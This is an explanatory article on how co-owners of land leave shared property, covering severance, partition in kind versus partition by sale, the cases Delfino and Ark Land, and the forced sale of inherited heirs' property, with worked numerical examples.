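# Partition and severance: how co-owners leave shared property, and how a shared AI system could be split

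## What do co-owners own, and how can one of them leave?

Co-ownership is the ownership of one thing by two or more people at the same time. English-speaking lawyers call these people cotenants, though the word here has nothing to do with renting. Some cotenants bought their land together, but more commonly they inherited it with siblings and other relatives, according to *Partition Laws*, Ishee and Moore's survey of American state law.

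Suppose a mother dies without a will and her house passes to her two children, Ruth and Daniel. Ruth lives in the house and wants to stay. Daniel lives in another city, needs money and wants to sell. Neither has wronged the other. Property law has rules about what each of them owns while they share the house and how either can end the co-ownership, but it has no general rule for deciding whose plan is better.

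### Shares in the whole

Each sibling owns half of the house as an undivided interest, which is a fractional share in the whole property. Daniel owns half of the kitchen and half of the roof, but no room is his alone. The size of a share determines how co-owners divide money, so each sibling takes half if they sell the house or let it to an outsider. Ishee and Moore explain that every tenant in common may use all of the property, whatever the size of their share. A cousin with a tenth could therefore sit in any room as freely as an aunt with nine tenths.

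An owner's fraction also does not depend on what that owner paid. Colorado Lawyer's *Partition Comes of Age* (2021), a guide for practitioners in that state, gives the example of two owners with equal titles, one of whom put $80,000 into the purchase and the other $20,000. Their combined stake later reaches $200,000. If a judge split it 80 to 20, into $160,000 and $40,000, an appeal court would send the case back. Colorado judges start from the equal titles, at $100,000 each, and then make each owner refund half of what the other put in. The larger contributor receives $40,000 and owes $10,000, so ends with $130,000, and the other ends with $70,000. Each owner recovers their contribution plus half of the growth in value, because their titles are equal.

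Ruth and Daniel probably hold the house as tenants in common. Each tenant in common can sell a share, give it away or leave it by will, separately from the others. The prefatory note to the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Partition of Heirs Property Act* (2010), a model law on inherited land that US states may adopt, describes tenancy in common as the default for relatives who inherit together. Courts also presume it when people acquire land by deed or will, unless the document very clearly shows a different intent.

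The alternative is usually a joint tenancy, which carries a right of survivorship. When one owner dies, the surviving owners take the dead owner's share, even if the will leaves it to someone else. LawShelf's *Joint Tenancy* gives the example of Ralph and Norton, who own an apartment building as joint tenants. Ralph leaves his interest to Alice in his will, but when he dies, Norton owns the whole building and Alice gets none of it. Norton's right comes ahead even of Ralph's creditors. Harvard Law School's *Concurrent or Common Ownership* reports a 2025 Maine case, *Estate of Priest*, in which a town had placed a tax lien on a couple's property and the couple paid it off in time. The court held that the lien had not by itself broken the joint tenancy, so the widow had become sole owner when her husband died.

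A joint tenancy traditionally requires four things, which lawyers call the four unities. LINZ's *Essential elements needed to create a joint tenancy*, a page from New Zealand's land information agency, sets them out:

- **Time:** the owners acquired their interests at the same moment.
- **Title:** they acquired them by the same document.
- **Interest:** their shares are equal, so two owners hold a half each and three hold a third each.
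- **Possession:** each has an equal right to possess the entire property.

In American practice the deed also needs the right words. North Dakota State University's model wording for a transfer to two people is "as joint tenants with right of survivorship and not as tenants in common".

A tenancy in common may have all four unities, but it needs only the unity of possession. The Canadian textbook chapter *Co-ownership* explains that two people are not co-owners if they possess land at different times, as when one holds it for life and the other takes it afterwards, or if they possess different parcels. Two of the exits described below differ in which unity they break. Breaking the unity of time, title or interest ends survivorship but leaves the owners sharing the property, while breaking the unity of possession ends the sharing.

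In some places, married couples can also hold property in a tenancy by the entirety. In Maryland, according to the People's Law Library, the law presumes this form whenever a married couple acquires property. It requires the four unities and carries survivorship, and divorce turns it into a tenancy in common. Its main difference from a joint tenancy is that it is harder to leave. The law-journal article *United States v. Craft* (2003) explains that one spouse alone can neither transfer an interest in the property nor ask a court to partition it, whereas a married joint tenant can do both. Most of what follows about one owner leaving alone therefore does not apply to it.

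### Why co-owners get stuck

Daniel cannot sell the whole house without Ruth's signature, because he owns only half of it. Ruth cannot keep him out, since he has as much right to be there as she has. But he does not want to live two hundred miles from his job, so that right is worth little to him. He cannot easily collect rent from Ruth either. According to Colorado Lawyer, courts generally do not make one cotenant pay rent to another without an agreement or an ouster, which means that one owner has shut the other out. Daniel therefore usually cannot claim rent while Ruth lives there and does not keep him out, though he could claim his share if she rented the house to other people and kept the money.

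So delay favours the sibling living in the house, at least until the bills arrive. Ruth may then be paying the taxes and repairing the roof of a house she only half owns, with no easy way to make the other owner share the decisions.

A majority of co-owners generally cannot bind the others. If four of five siblings with equal shares wanted to sell, they could transfer their own four fifths, but they generally could not transfer the last fifth or commit its owner to a lease or a mortgage. A company has directors, votes and a constitution that its members accepted when they joined, but ordinary cotenants have none of these unless they agree to them in writing, which people who inherit property together have seldom done. According to the Uniform Law Commission, estate planners routinely advise wealthier clients to sign a co-ownership agreement or move the property into a limited liability company.

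### Selling the share, severing, partitioning

Daniel can sell his half to anyone, or give it away, without asking Ruth. A parent who tries to prevent this may fail. Harvard Law School describes a homeowner whose trust passed her home to her three children on condition that they sell only to one another, at a low price. The restriction was meant to keep the house in the family, but it was void. A buyer would probably pay Daniel a good deal less than half of what the empty house would fetch, because Ruth lives there. She would keep her undivided half, but her new cotenant would be a stranger with every right Daniel had, including the right to go to court.

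Severance addresses a different problem and applies only to joint tenancies. If the mother had instead transferred the house to Ruth and Daniel as joint tenants while she was alive, Ruth would take Daniel's half if he died first. Daniel's daughter would get nothing, whatever his will provided. By severing, Daniel would turn his interest into a tenancy in common, so he could leave his half to his daughter. He would also lose the right to take Ruth's half if she died first. The siblings would still share the house with the same rights to use it, and they would still disagree about selling it. The steps required for severance vary by state.

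People who confuse severance with partition can lose a great deal. Singer (2026), in *Pennsylvania does not allow joint tenants to sever the right of survivorship*, describes a mother who had made herself and her son joint tenants of her property. She later sued for partition, which would have ended the sharing altogether, and then tried the smaller remedy of severance by signing a deed of her half from herself to herself. She died while the partition suit was pending, having left her half to her daughter. The daughter's claim depended on that deed, but in Pennsylvania such a deed does not sever a joint tenancy.

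Partition lets an owner leave by ending the co-ownership itself. The owners can agree to it, and if they cannot, any one of them can ask a court to order it. The court then either divides the property into separately owned parts or has it sold and divides the money. A house like Ruth's is hard to divide, so the choice between division and sale matters a lot to her.

Daniel needs neither Ruth's consent nor a reason to sue for partition. The Uniform Law Commission describes the right to sue as universal among cotenants. Even an owner with five percent or less has it, as does one who bought in last month to property that a family has held for generations. The Commission's description is stronger evidence because it wrote its model law to curb what it regarded as abuses of partition and to protect families from forced sales, yet left the right to sue untouched.

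There are few defences to partition. In Colorado, courts have recognised an agreement not to partition, interests that do not run at the same time, and a claim to a homestead exemption, which shields a family home. Colorado Lawyer reports that they seldom accept hardship or the bad conduct of the person suing as a reason to refuse, and that they have called the right to partition "absolute". If Ruth told the judge that she had nursed their mother in the house for ten years while Daniel never visited, she would not have given a defence. "Absolute" is a slight overstatement, because a court may infer an agreement not to partition from the way the owners planned to run the property together. A divorce decree can also limit what a former spouse may obtain.

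Many cotenants don't know that a single owner can get a court to sell the whole property. Studies that the Commission cites found owners who thought they were safe because they lived on the land, farmed it and paid the taxes. They also believed that nobody could force a sale unless a majority of the owners agreed, so they felt more secure as the family grew. Many learned the actual rule only after someone had filed suit. Their mistake is understandable, since even a majority cannot sell the whole property by vote.

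### Where the right to partition comes from

Roman law had actions for dividing shared property. In the Digest, a sixth-century collection of juristic writings that Scott (1932) translated into English in *The Digest or Pandects*, the jurist Gaius traces the heirs' action for dividing an estate to the Twelve Tables, the Roman code of the fifth century BC. He explains that co-heirs who wished to give up common ownership needed a way to distribute the property. Another action, the *actio communi dividundo*, covered things that people owned in common for other reasons, such as a joint purchase or a legacy. The jurist Paulus adds that it was available even when only some of the owners wanted a division.

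Baytemir Tarhan (2025) explains that partition in Roman law belonged to a small class of "double" actions, in which each party was both plaintiff and defendant because they had no true opposition between them and the judgment did the same thing for both. The jurists had to settle whom to call the plaintiff, and chose whoever had gone to court first. South African courts still use the action under its Latin name. According to Mondaq's *Actio communi dividundo*, the action's basic idea is that no one normally has to remain a co-owner against their will.

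England developed the right much later and separately. At common law, coparceners (sisters who inherited together because there was no male heir) could compel one another to divide the land, but joint tenants and tenants in common needed everyone's consent. Parliament changed this in 1539 with a statute that *Alexander's British statutes in force in Maryland* (Alexander, 1912) reprints. According to the preamble, no co-owner could know which part was his, and none could divide without the others, so some had used force to fell all the trees, pull down the houses and keep the proceeds, while the rest had no sure remedy.

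Shared ownership gave each owner an incentive to commit the crime described in the complaint. If an owner of half the land fells an oak worth ten pounds, he gains ten pounds and loses only five pounds' worth of his own property. If he waits, his cotenant may fell it first. Once the land is divided, an owner who fells an oak on his own parcel bears the whole loss. Parliament therefore justified partition by the damage people do to property they cannot stop sharing, whereas the South African account starts from the owner's freedom to leave.

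Under the statute's enacting words, which Alexander also gives, joint tenants and tenants in common with inheritable estates could be "coacted and compelled" to partition by a writ from the Court of Chancery, just as coparceners could. The statute left out people who held land only for life or for a term of years, but Parliament included them the following year in an act that Alexander also prints. That act added a proviso that a partition should not harm anyone who was not a party to it. Maryland lawyers still counted both acts as law in 1912. Ishee and Moore list the current partition rules for all fifty American states.

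The Tudor statutes gave a co-owner the right to have the property divided. English courts could not order a sale instead, even if every other owner preferred one, until Parliament passed the Partition Act of 1868. The textbook chapter *Section III Partition* describes how strictly judges applied this rule in *Turner v. Morgan* (1803). A will had left a house to three people equally, and one of them bought another's third. The court ordered the house divided between the two remaining owners. The owner of the single third objected that the other had received all the chimneys, all the fireplaces and the only staircase, but the court let the division stand.

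## When does a court divide the property, and when does it sell it?

The judges in *Turner v. Morgan* had to divide the house even though one owner ended up without a staircase. An American judge today could order a sale instead. Every state allows both remedies, according to *Ark Land Company v. Rhonda Gail Harper* (Davis, 2004), a decision of West Virginia's highest court. Lawyers call the division "partition in kind" and the sale "partition by sale." Most American courts say they prefer division, but they often order a sale.

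### From filing to final order

A partition suit begins when one cotenant files a complaint against the others. The judge first determines who owns the property and in what shares. With Ruth and Daniel this is easy, but it can take months if several generations of owners have died without wills.

In many states the judge then appoints commissioners, who inspect the land and advise whether they can divide it fairly. Other states use a referee or a committee. The owners may object to the commissioners' report, and the judge may then hear the evidence again. Partition cases generally have no jury because, as Davis explains, they historically belonged to courts of equity, which sat without one.

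In *Green v. Green* (2022), a Delaware dispute over farmland, the commissioners thought the land's best use was housing, so they proposed dividing it into four lots of about 21.6 acres each with nearly equal road frontage. Equal acreage is fair only if each acre is worth about the same. In *Wilcox v. Wilcox*, brothers dividing their land agreed that its forest was worth $1,500 an acre and its farmland $7,000. They valued 2.8 acres of commercial land at $84,000, or $30,000 an acre. The judge was willing to accommodate each brother's wishes about where the lines went, but his main duty was to give each brother land of the right value.

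The court must also decide who gets which parcel. *Open-Source Property* (Clowney, Grimmelmann and colleagues, 2018), a casebook for American law students, describes a Minnesota case in which the court awarded cotenants the parcel that contained their home. An Oklahoma court considered which cotenant owned the land next door. Louisiana courts, by contrast, divide land only if they can create parcels of equal value, and the owners then draw lots.

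Elsewhere, courts can correct an uneven division with money. Suppose two siblings own equal shares of a farm, and a stream divides it into parcels worth $220,000 and $180,000. The sibling who takes the more valuable parcel pays the other $20,000, so each ends up with $200,000. Lawyers call this payment owelty. In an appeal about whether a court could use owelty to make a division possible, Justice Cassel traced the power to the law's long-standing preference for partition in kind. Without owelty, a judge would have to sell any land that could not be divided into parcels whose values matched the owners' shares.

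A court can also allow or order one co-owner to buy out the other, instead of dividing the land or selling it to an outsider. In Vermont, the judge in *Craig Wich v. Laura Corcoran* gave each of two former spouses time to buy the other out of a 65-acre property with a house and horse barns, and would hear proposals for a sale only if neither could. Zigadto's *Property Law Appellate Court Opinion* summarises a Connecticut case in which the trial judge found that one co-owner had only a minimal interest and ordered the other to pay him $2,000 for it, a decision he appealed.

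If the court orders a sale, an officer of the court usually conducts it. In *Heather Morcroft v. Gregory Morcroft et al.*, Heather Morcroft filed suit in Vermont in September 2023. The parties proceeded without commissioners, and the judge ordered a sale in May 2024. A special master sold the property that November for the full asking price of $399,000. The process took fourteen months, which is quick for a lawsuit. The price was also better than in many court sales, since auction prices tend to be below market value.

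Before the court pays out any money, it settles what the owners owe one another. The details vary by state, but these rules are common. An owner who paid more than their share of the taxes or mortgage can recover the excess from the others, and can usually do the same for necessary repairs. An owner who improved the property gets credit for the value the improvement added, which may be less than it cost. The owners share any rent from outsiders. An owner who simply lived there usually owes no rent, although some courts subtract the value of living there from what that owner claims for taxes and repairs.

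Suppose Ruth and Daniel's house sells for $300,000 after costs. Ruth has paid $12,000 in taxes, $20,000 for a roof, and $30,000 for a kitchen that raised the price by $18,000. She has also collected $10,000 in rent from a lodger. The siblings start at $150,000 each. Daniel owes Ruth $16,000 for half of the taxes and the roof, and $9,000 for half of the value the kitchen added. Ruth does not recover the other $12,000 she spent on the kitchen. She owes Daniel $5,000 for half of the lodger's rent. Daniel therefore receives $130,000 and Ruth $170,000.

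Co-owners can still be settling accounts after the dispute over the property itself has ended. In *Brown v. Brown*, a California court gave judgment in March 2019 but left costs and damages for later. The plaintiff died in March 2023, before those were decided. His estate asked for about $23,500 in costs and $84,000 for lost value that it blamed on the defendant's treatment of the property. It also asked the court to triple the $84,000 to $252,000 under a California statute.

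### The preference for division

The usual American rule is that the court divides the property unless the person who wants a sale can show a good reason against division. According to Davis, the rule favors division because each owner still has land afterward and nobody is forced to sell. Money is also an imperfect substitute for a particular piece of land, especially for someone who wanted it for a particular purpose.

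States differ on how strong the reason for a sale must be. Many have required the person seeking a sale to show that division is impracticable or would cause "great prejudice", which in practice usually means a serious loss of value. *Delfino v. Vealencis* (Healey, 1980) sets out Connecticut's rule, which requires both that the physical character of the land make division impracticable or inequitable and that a sale better promote the owners' interests. West Virginia allows a sale only if the land cannot be conveniently divided and a sale would promote the interests of at least one owner without prejudicing the others.

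California no longer requires an owner to prove great prejudice to obtain a sale, although the presumption in favour of division remains, according to *Partition by Sale vs. Partition In-Kind*, a guide by the law firm Talkov Law. Judges there consider whether local subdivision law permits the division, whether compensatory payments could make the parcels roughly equal, and whether division would substantially reduce the property's value, according to *Which Remedy*, a training article for California lawyers. Talkov Law gives the example of a 17.4-acre film studio whose layout was so unusual that splitting it would have destroyed $1.5 million of its value.

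The burden of proof can also fall on the owner who wants to keep the land. In the Supreme Court of Iowa's *Wihlm v. Campbell*, two owners asked for a sale of several parcels and a third asked for division. The trial judge ruled that the third had failed to prove her case. The burden matters because the owner who carries it loses if neither side has good evidence. The court later withdrew the opinion from the bound reports, so it carries little weight as precedent.

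### Should money decide?

Courts disagree mostly about how to weigh a loss of value. The simplest approach is to order a sale if the whole property would sell for materially more than the separate parcels combined. In *Croston v. Male* (1904), West Virginia's court called this comparison "a fair test" of whether a sale would promote the owners' interests. In *Garlow v. Murphy* (1932), it went further and treated a material loss of value as enough to require a sale. *Partition and Revelation* (Chang and Fennell, 2014) describes similar rules in Japan's Civil Code and China's Property Law of 2007, under which a court divides the property unless division is infeasible or would significantly reduce its value.

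Under this economics-only test, appraisers can estimate both prices and the other side can challenge their figures, so a judge does not have to decide whose feelings about a farm are sincere. The test also leaves more money to divide. But it counts only the land's price, even when an owner wants to stay there. Under the rival test, a judge weighs all the circumstances, including how long the owners have held the land, who lives or works there and what they would lose by leaving.

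*Delfino v. Vealencis* is the best-known decision for the second test. Angelo and William Delfino owned 99/144 of a 20.5-acre parcel in Bristol, Connecticut, and Helen Vealencis owned the other 45/144 (about 31 percent). She lived in a house at the western end and ran a rubbish-removal business from there, which parked and repaired its trucks on the property but brought no rubbish to it. The Delfinos, one of whom was a developer, wanted to build houses on 45 lots. They sued for a sale in 1978, and Vealencis asked for division instead.

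The trial judge ordered an auction. He thought her business would make it hard to get planning permission for the houses and would lower the price of the lots. If she kept the acre around her house, the developers would lose three lots and have to reroute a road. He also found that her business broke the zoning rules, which suggested it might soon have to close anyway.

The Connecticut Supreme Court reversed the order in an opinion by Healey. It found division clearly practicable because there were only two competing interests in a nearly rectangular parcel, with the house at one end and access from several roads. It rejected the zoning finding because neither side had put the zoning rules in evidence. Vealencis's family had run the business there since the 1920s, and the city had licensed it every year. The court also dismissed the prediction about planning permission as speculation. Healey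 accepted that the worries about lot prices and the road might have some validity, but he held that they could not settle the case. A court had to consider the interests of every owner, and Vealencis would have lost her home and perhaps her livelihood in a sale.

Vealencis gained much less from this victory than the opinion might suggest. Clowney and colleagues, drawing on research by Thomas Merrill and Henry Smith for another casebook, report that on remand she received three lots, including her homestead, which totaled about an acre and were worth $72,000. She also had to pay the Delfinos $26,000 in owelty for the harm that her business would do to their development. Her net benefit was $46,000, by the casebook's estimate less than a quarter of what she was due. Three years later the Delfinos sold their roughly 19 acres for $725,000. At that price her share of the whole would have been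 worth about $249,000, although land prices may have risen in the meantime.

The new developer then left a strip of land two feet wide between her lot and the rest of the subdivision. This cut her off from the nearest road and its sewer and water connections, so she had to rely on a well, a septic tank and a narrow right of way. Her trucks could no longer enter the subdivision, even though she had already paid for the harm they would do there. She was still running the business when she died in 1990.

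Her case shows that choosing between division and sale doesn't settle the whole dispute. Healey held that the developers' losses did not justify a sale, but the trial court later charged her for those losses. He also expressly left open whether the one-acre parcel matched her share. An owner who wins a division therefore still needs a fair valuation and guaranteed access to roads and services.

### The family home and the coal

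*Ark Land* involved much more money. The Caudill family had owned about 75 acres in Lincoln County, West Virginia, for nearly a century, with a farmhouse from around 1920, some small barns and a garden. In 2001 a coal company, Ark Land, bought out several relatives and acquired a 67.5 percent interest. It wanted the whole property for surface mining, but the remaining heirs refused to sell, so that October it sued to force a sale.

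Three commissioners concluded that the land could not be conveniently divided. The heirs objected, so the trial judge heard witnesses himself. Gary Acord, a mining engineer testifying for the heirs, said that the land around the house had no coal under it and that the court could separate that land from the rest. Ark Land's experts testified that dividing the property this way would add several million dollars to the cost of mining. The judge ordered a sale. He accepted that the heirs were sincerely attached to the "home place", but reasoned that all the owners would gain financially. While the heirs appealed, Ark Land agreed to buy the property for $500,000.

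The state's highest court reversed the order in May 2004. Davis explained that the old test from *Garlow* came from a version of the statute that did not protect owners from prejudice. Legislators had added that protection in 1931, and it was not limited to financial prejudice. She held that price could not be the only test. A court could also consider long ownership and emotional attachment, which "should ordinarily control" if the land could be divided with only some economic inconvenience to the other side. The court ordered a division along the lines that Acord had proposed.

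Davis relied partly on *Eli v. Eli*, a 1997 South Dakota case about more than 100 acres of family farmland. An expert had testified that dividing the land would lower its value by $50 to $100 an acre. That is only about $5,000 to $10,000 on 100 acres, so the loss was easy to outweigh. Ark Land claimed a loss of several million dollars, which makes *Ark Land* a far stronger statement of the rule.

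She also argued that Ark Land had created the extra value itself, by buying land for a profitable use and then pointing to the profit. If that were enough to force a sale, a company could always evict the existing co-owners. This argument is only partly convincing, because the coal was there before the company arrived and another mining firm might have paid for it too. Her better argument is that Ark Land took a risk by buying from some relatives before it knew whether the rest would sell. It could have made its purchases conditional on everyone's agreement, and there was no good reason for the heirs to bear a risk that the company chose to take.

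Chief Justice Maynard (2004), in *Ark Land Company v. Rhonda Gail Harper*, agreed with the new rule but would still have ordered a sale. He pointed out that nobody had lived in the house for years and that the heirs used it at most for weekends. Most of the family had already sold. He thought his colleagues would have decided differently if the land had been needed for a four-lane highway, and he considered coal mining equally important. His point about the house is serious, because Vealencis stood to lose her only home and the Caudill heirs did not. The highway comparison is weaker, because a government that takes land for a road acts for the public and has to justify the taking on that basis, whereas Ark Land wanted its co-owners' share for its own business.

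### Putting a value on attachment

Miceli and Sirmans (2000), in *Partition of Real Estate; or, Breaking Up Is (Not) Hard to Do*, propose that courts choose whichever remedy gives the land the greatest total value to its owners. A sale preserves the extra value of keeping the land whole, but an unwilling owner loses any personal value her share had to her above its market price. Under their rule, the court should divide the land whenever doing so would not lower its market value. If division would lower the market value, the court should divide only if that loss is smaller than the total personal value the unwilling owners would lose in a sale.

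Suppose Ruth and Daniel also inherit a farm that would sell for $600,000 whole. If it were divided in half, each parcel would sell for $270,000, or $540,000 together, so division would reduce the farm's market value by $60,000. Daniel cares only about the money, but Ruth would value her half at more than its market price because she grew up there.

| | Ruth's attachment is worth $90,000 to her | Ruth's attachment is worth $30,000 to her |
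|---|---|---|
| Total value if the court divides | $630,000 | $570,000 |
| Total value if the court sells | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Economics-only test | Sell | Sell |
| Miceli and Sirmans | Divide | Sell |

The tests give different results in the first case. A sale would bring in $60,000 more than the divided land is worth on the market, but Ruth would lose $90,000 of value that no buyer would pay her for. Division would leave Daniel $30,000 worse off than a sale, but the court could correct that with owelty by having Ruth pay him $30,000. He would then have $300,000, the same as from a sale. Ruth would have land worth $360,000 to her, or $330,000 after the payment, which is better than $300,000 in cash.

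Miceli and Sirmans reviewed the case law and concluded that courts had developed a standard reflecting this trade-off. *Ark Land*, decided four years later, fits that standard less well. If the company's experts were right about the cost, division would pass the test only if the heirs' attachment to the land was worth several million dollars to them. Davis never asked what it was worth, and treated it as a different kind of reason, one that money would not ordinarily outweigh. Her approach protects people who could never prove a figure, but it gives judges little guidance about how large a loss would justify a sale.

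The economists' standard has the opposite problem, since it depends on how much the owner values the land, which only she knows. Ruth has reason to exaggerate that value in court. One answer is to make her prove it with a bid. Chang and Fennell discuss Abraham Bell and Gideon Parchomovsky, who favour a sale in every case because an owner who truly values the land can win the auction.

But an owner who values land highly may still be unable to pay for it. If the farm's price were $600,000, Ruth would need $300,000 to buy Daniel's half. Chang and Fennell note that the winning bidder in an American partition sale has to pay in cash. Taiwanese banks offer loans within a week of an auction, but they lend against the property's assessed value, which doesn't include its sentimental value. Bidding also works badly if several relatives love different parts of the land. The combined value they place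 on those parts might exceed what a developer would pay to keep the land whole, but the developer can still outbid each relative separately.

### Bargaining before the judgment

Most co-owners who want to separate don't need a judge to choose between division and sale. Chang and Fennell cite data from Taiwan in which about 92.6 percent of those seeking to end co-ownership reached an agreement. The legal rule still affects these owners, because each knows what a court would do.

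If Ruth's attachment is worth $90,000 and the court would sell, she would pay up to $60,000 to have the farm divided instead. Daniel would accept anything above $30,000. Both would gain from a price in between, but they may spend a lot of time and money fighting over it. Chang and Fennell point out that a better auction can make this worse. If the auction would push Ruth to bid close to what the farm is worth to her, Daniel may refuse a sensible division and wait for his half of her bid.

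A firm rule of division creates the opposite problem. If Ruth's attachment were worth only $30,000, she would be equally happy with half the land or $300,000 from a sale, while Daniel would be $30,000 better off with the sale. She could then threaten to insist on division unless he paid her part of his gain.

Delay also gives owners leverage. *Justice Delayed Is Justice Denied* (Baucells and Lippman, 2001) models an indivisible asset with two owners. One owns almost all of it, and the other owns a tiny share but can block a sale until a court rules. The majority owner pays the minority owner to avoid the wait. The payment depends on the value of the asset, the length of the delay and the discount rate, which measures how much less future money is worth than money now. For an asset worth $1 million, a two-year delay at a discount rate of five percent costs about $93,000 before legal fees.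 The minority owner can demand part of that sum even if their share is worth almost nothing.

### Why courts often sell anyway

Chang and Fennell report that scholars think American courts usually order sales, despite the stated preference for division. This is an expert impression rather than a count. The Uniform Law Commission has the same impression, and adds that courts have sold land they could easily have divided, sometimes when nobody had asked for a sale.

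The evidence available to each side probably explains part of this. The owner who wants a sale can call an appraiser to estimate how much value division would destroy, while the owner who wants to stay has only her testimony about what the place means to her. Singer (2020), in *Physical partition denied when the sale value significantly exceeds the value of the separate parcels*, reports a case that a co-owner lost in this way, despite her attachment to the land. So in practice courts still apply the economics-only test even where they have the power to weigh everything else.

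Some property, such as Ruth and Daniel's house, is also hard to divide, and subdivision rules may forbid small lots. Healey noted that division becomes much less practicable as the number of owners grows. Five years after *Delfino*, the same court upheld a sale of 105 acres in *Borzencki v. Estate of Stakum*, although the losing side argued that the land could have been divided. Appeals offer limited protection because higher courts generally defer to the trial judge's choice of remedy.

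A sale is also less work for the court. Division requires a survey, a valuation of each parcel, rights of way and perhaps an owelty payment that someone cannot afford, whereas the court can divide the money from a sale exactly. Owners whose land is easy to divide are probably also more likely to agree on a division themselves, which would leave judges with a larger proportion of difficult cases. That would explain some of the sales, but not sales of easily divided land.

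### England

English law has no comparable preference for division. Under the Trusts of Land and Appointment of Trustees Act 1996, co-owners hold the legal title as trustees, usually for their own benefit. Section 7 lets trustees divide the land among adult beneficiaries who all consent. If they cannot agree, section 14 allows anyone with an interest in the property to apply to the court, and the usual outcome is a sale.

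However, a judge does not have to order a sale. Section 15 requires judges to consider why the owners hold the property, what the people who set up the trust intended, the welfare of any child who lives there and the interests of lenders with a claim on an owner's share. Co-owners in an English court therefore usually argue about whether to sell now, later or not at all. If Ruth were raising young children in the house, a judge might postpone the sale until they were older, and Daniel would have to wait for his money.

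## Who loses when inherited land is sold by court order?

Ruth and Daniel are only two owners, but inherited land can have dozens, some of whom have never met. Families in many parts of the United States call it heirs' property, which means land that relatives hold in common, usually because someone died without a will. The same partition rules apply, but these owners have more to fear from them because the shares are smaller and easier to buy, and few relatives can afford to bid if a court orders a sale.

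### How the shares multiply

Suppose a farmer dies without a will and leaves four children, and every descendant has four children too. Each child inherits a quarter of the farm. After they die, 16 grandchildren own 1/16 each, and a generation later 64 great-grandchildren own 1/64 each. If the farm is worth $100,000, a great-grandchild's share is worth about $1,560 on paper. Any one of the 64 can still ask a court to partition the whole farm.

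Real family trees are less regular. Gorey's article for a land-policy institute, *Understanding Heirs Property* (2025), gives the example of four children, 13 grandchildren and 42 great-grandchildren. The Nation's *Black Lands Matter* describes a tract of Arkansas woodland that Griffin Henry Belk, a formerly enslaved farmer, bought in the late nineteenth century. His great-great-granddaughter Karama Neal shares it with about 150 relatives. She wanted to clear the title (establish on the record who owns the land), so she had to find the missing relatives. Each one she found was another person who might sell a share or give in to pressure to sell.

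The more owners a property has, the more likely it is that at least one will want to cash out. If each owner has a 2 percent chance of wanting to do so in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one will is about 8 percent with four owners and about 73 percent with 64.

Many Americans die without a will. *Historic Partition Law Reform* (Mitchell 2019) cites studies in which between 41 and 68 percent had none. In one unpublished dataset, about 64 percent of white respondents had made a will, compared with about 24 percent of Black respondents. Black college graduates were less likely to have one than white respondents who had not finished high school. In an early 1980s survey of 1,708 Black landowners in five southern states, 81 percent had no will. Scholars have suggested that Black families distrusted the courts, lacked access to lawyers after the Civil War or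 preferred to pass land on by custom, but Mitchell says that nobody has tested these explanations rigorously.

A will may not prevent the problem. If the farmer had willed the farm to his four children equally, they would still have been tenants in common. Mavis Gragg, a North Carolina attorney whom Gorey interviewed, points out that a will covers only one transfer. She recommends a trust or a family company, which can hold the land for several generations but costs thousands of dollars to set up.

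### Buying one share to get the whole

The Uniform Law Commission says that speculators often buy a very small interest in a family's land only to get a court-ordered sale. Suppose one of the 16 grandchildren lives in another state and has never received anything from the farm. A speculator offers her $3,000 for her share. A sixteenth of $100,000 is $6,250, but she may be glad to have the $3,000.

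The speculator is now a cotenant, so he can file for partition. He asks for a sale, arguing that 16 small parcels would together be worth less than the whole farm. If the judge agrees, the farm usually goes to auction.

The cousins may want to keep the farm but be unable to bid for it. According to the Commission, banks will not accept an undivided interest as collateral, and many of these families have few other assets. The cousins cannot mortgage the whole farm unless the speculator agrees. *Forced Sale Risk* (Mitchell, Malpezzi and Green, 2010) reports that the winning bidder usually has to pay cash at once, whereas a buyer in an ordinary sale commonly has 30 to 60 days to arrange a loan.

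Few outsiders are likely to bid either. Many states run partition auctions under the rules for selling a debtor's land, which often allow less than a month between the first notice and the sale. The notice may be a short newspaper entry that gives only the land's legal description. In one Alaska debt sale, the notice for more than 562 acres was a list of lot and section numbers. The speculator already knows the land and has cash ready, so he may face almost no competition.

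Relatives can use the same method against one another. In *Plouffe v. Hastings*, a Delaware case that Mitchell and colleagues describe, two co-owners who had hoped to buy the family farm cheaply tried to stop its sale because the other owners had advertised it more widely than the court required. The court allowed the extra advertising.

### What the owners are left with

Suppose an appraiser values the farm at $100,000 whole and $90,000 in separate parcels. A judge applying the economics-only test would order a sale to save the owners $10,000. But the farm then sells for only $70,000 at auction.

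The court also deducts fees before it pays the owners. In the many states that let courts award attorney's fees in partition cases, these are usually ten percent of the sale price, according to the Uniform Law Commission. Commissioners or referees often take another five percent or more. Dividing the land costs money too, so the table applies the same 15 percent to both division and sale.

| | Division | Sale |
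|---|---|---|
| Value the judge compares | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| Value the owners actually obtain | $90,000 | $70,000 |
| Fees at 15 percent | $13,500 | $10,500 |
| Left for the owners | $76,500 | $59,500 |

The sale leaves the owners $17,000 worse off than division would have. With equal fees, it would have helped them only if the auction had brought more than $90,000. Similarly, the farm that Ruth and Daniel inherited was worth $600,000 whole and $540,000 in halves, so an auction discount of ten percent would cancel the advantage of selling it.

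If the speculator wins the auction, he pays $70,000 and gets back about $3,700 for his one-sixteenth share. Including the $3,000 he paid for that share, he has spent about $69,300 on land worth $100,000. The fees deducted from the sale proceeds can include his lawyer's, so the cousins may help pay for the suit against them. They receive about $55,800 for shares worth $93,750 at market value, and still have to pay any lawyer they hired to oppose him.

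The speculator therefore gains most of what the cousins lose. The land is still worth $100,000 after the auction, so a test based only on preserving its value leaves out the family's loss. Miceli and Sirmans's standard assumes that unwilling owners lose only the value they place on the land above its market price. Mitchell and colleagues make a related objection, that owners also lose part of the market price when the land sells for less at auction.

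When courts order a sale, they often overlook the low price it is likely to bring. In a New York case that Mitchell and colleagues discuss, one side valued a Brooklyn property at $77 million whole and $75.8 million divided, a difference of less than two percent. The court ordered a sale, with no indication that it had considered the likely auction price. Yet when owners later complain that the price was too low, judges often answer that forced sales do not bring market value. A West Virginia court noted in 1999 that courts had often upheld bids of half the appraised value or less. The Uniform Law Commission reports that some courts have confirmed sales at a fifth of market value or less, because they intervene only if the price would "shock the conscience".

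### How large is the discount?

The 30 percent discount in the example is invented. Mitchell and colleagues did not measure any partition sales. The closest figures they found came from three studies of foreclosed property resold by its new owners, mostly lenders. The studies covered 62 condominiums in Baton Rouge, 2,482 home sales in Arlington, Texas, and 90 sales of apartment buildings in Phoenix. Each found that foreclosed property sold for 22 to 24 percent less than comparable property. No court was forcing these owners to sell, but many wanted to sell quickly.

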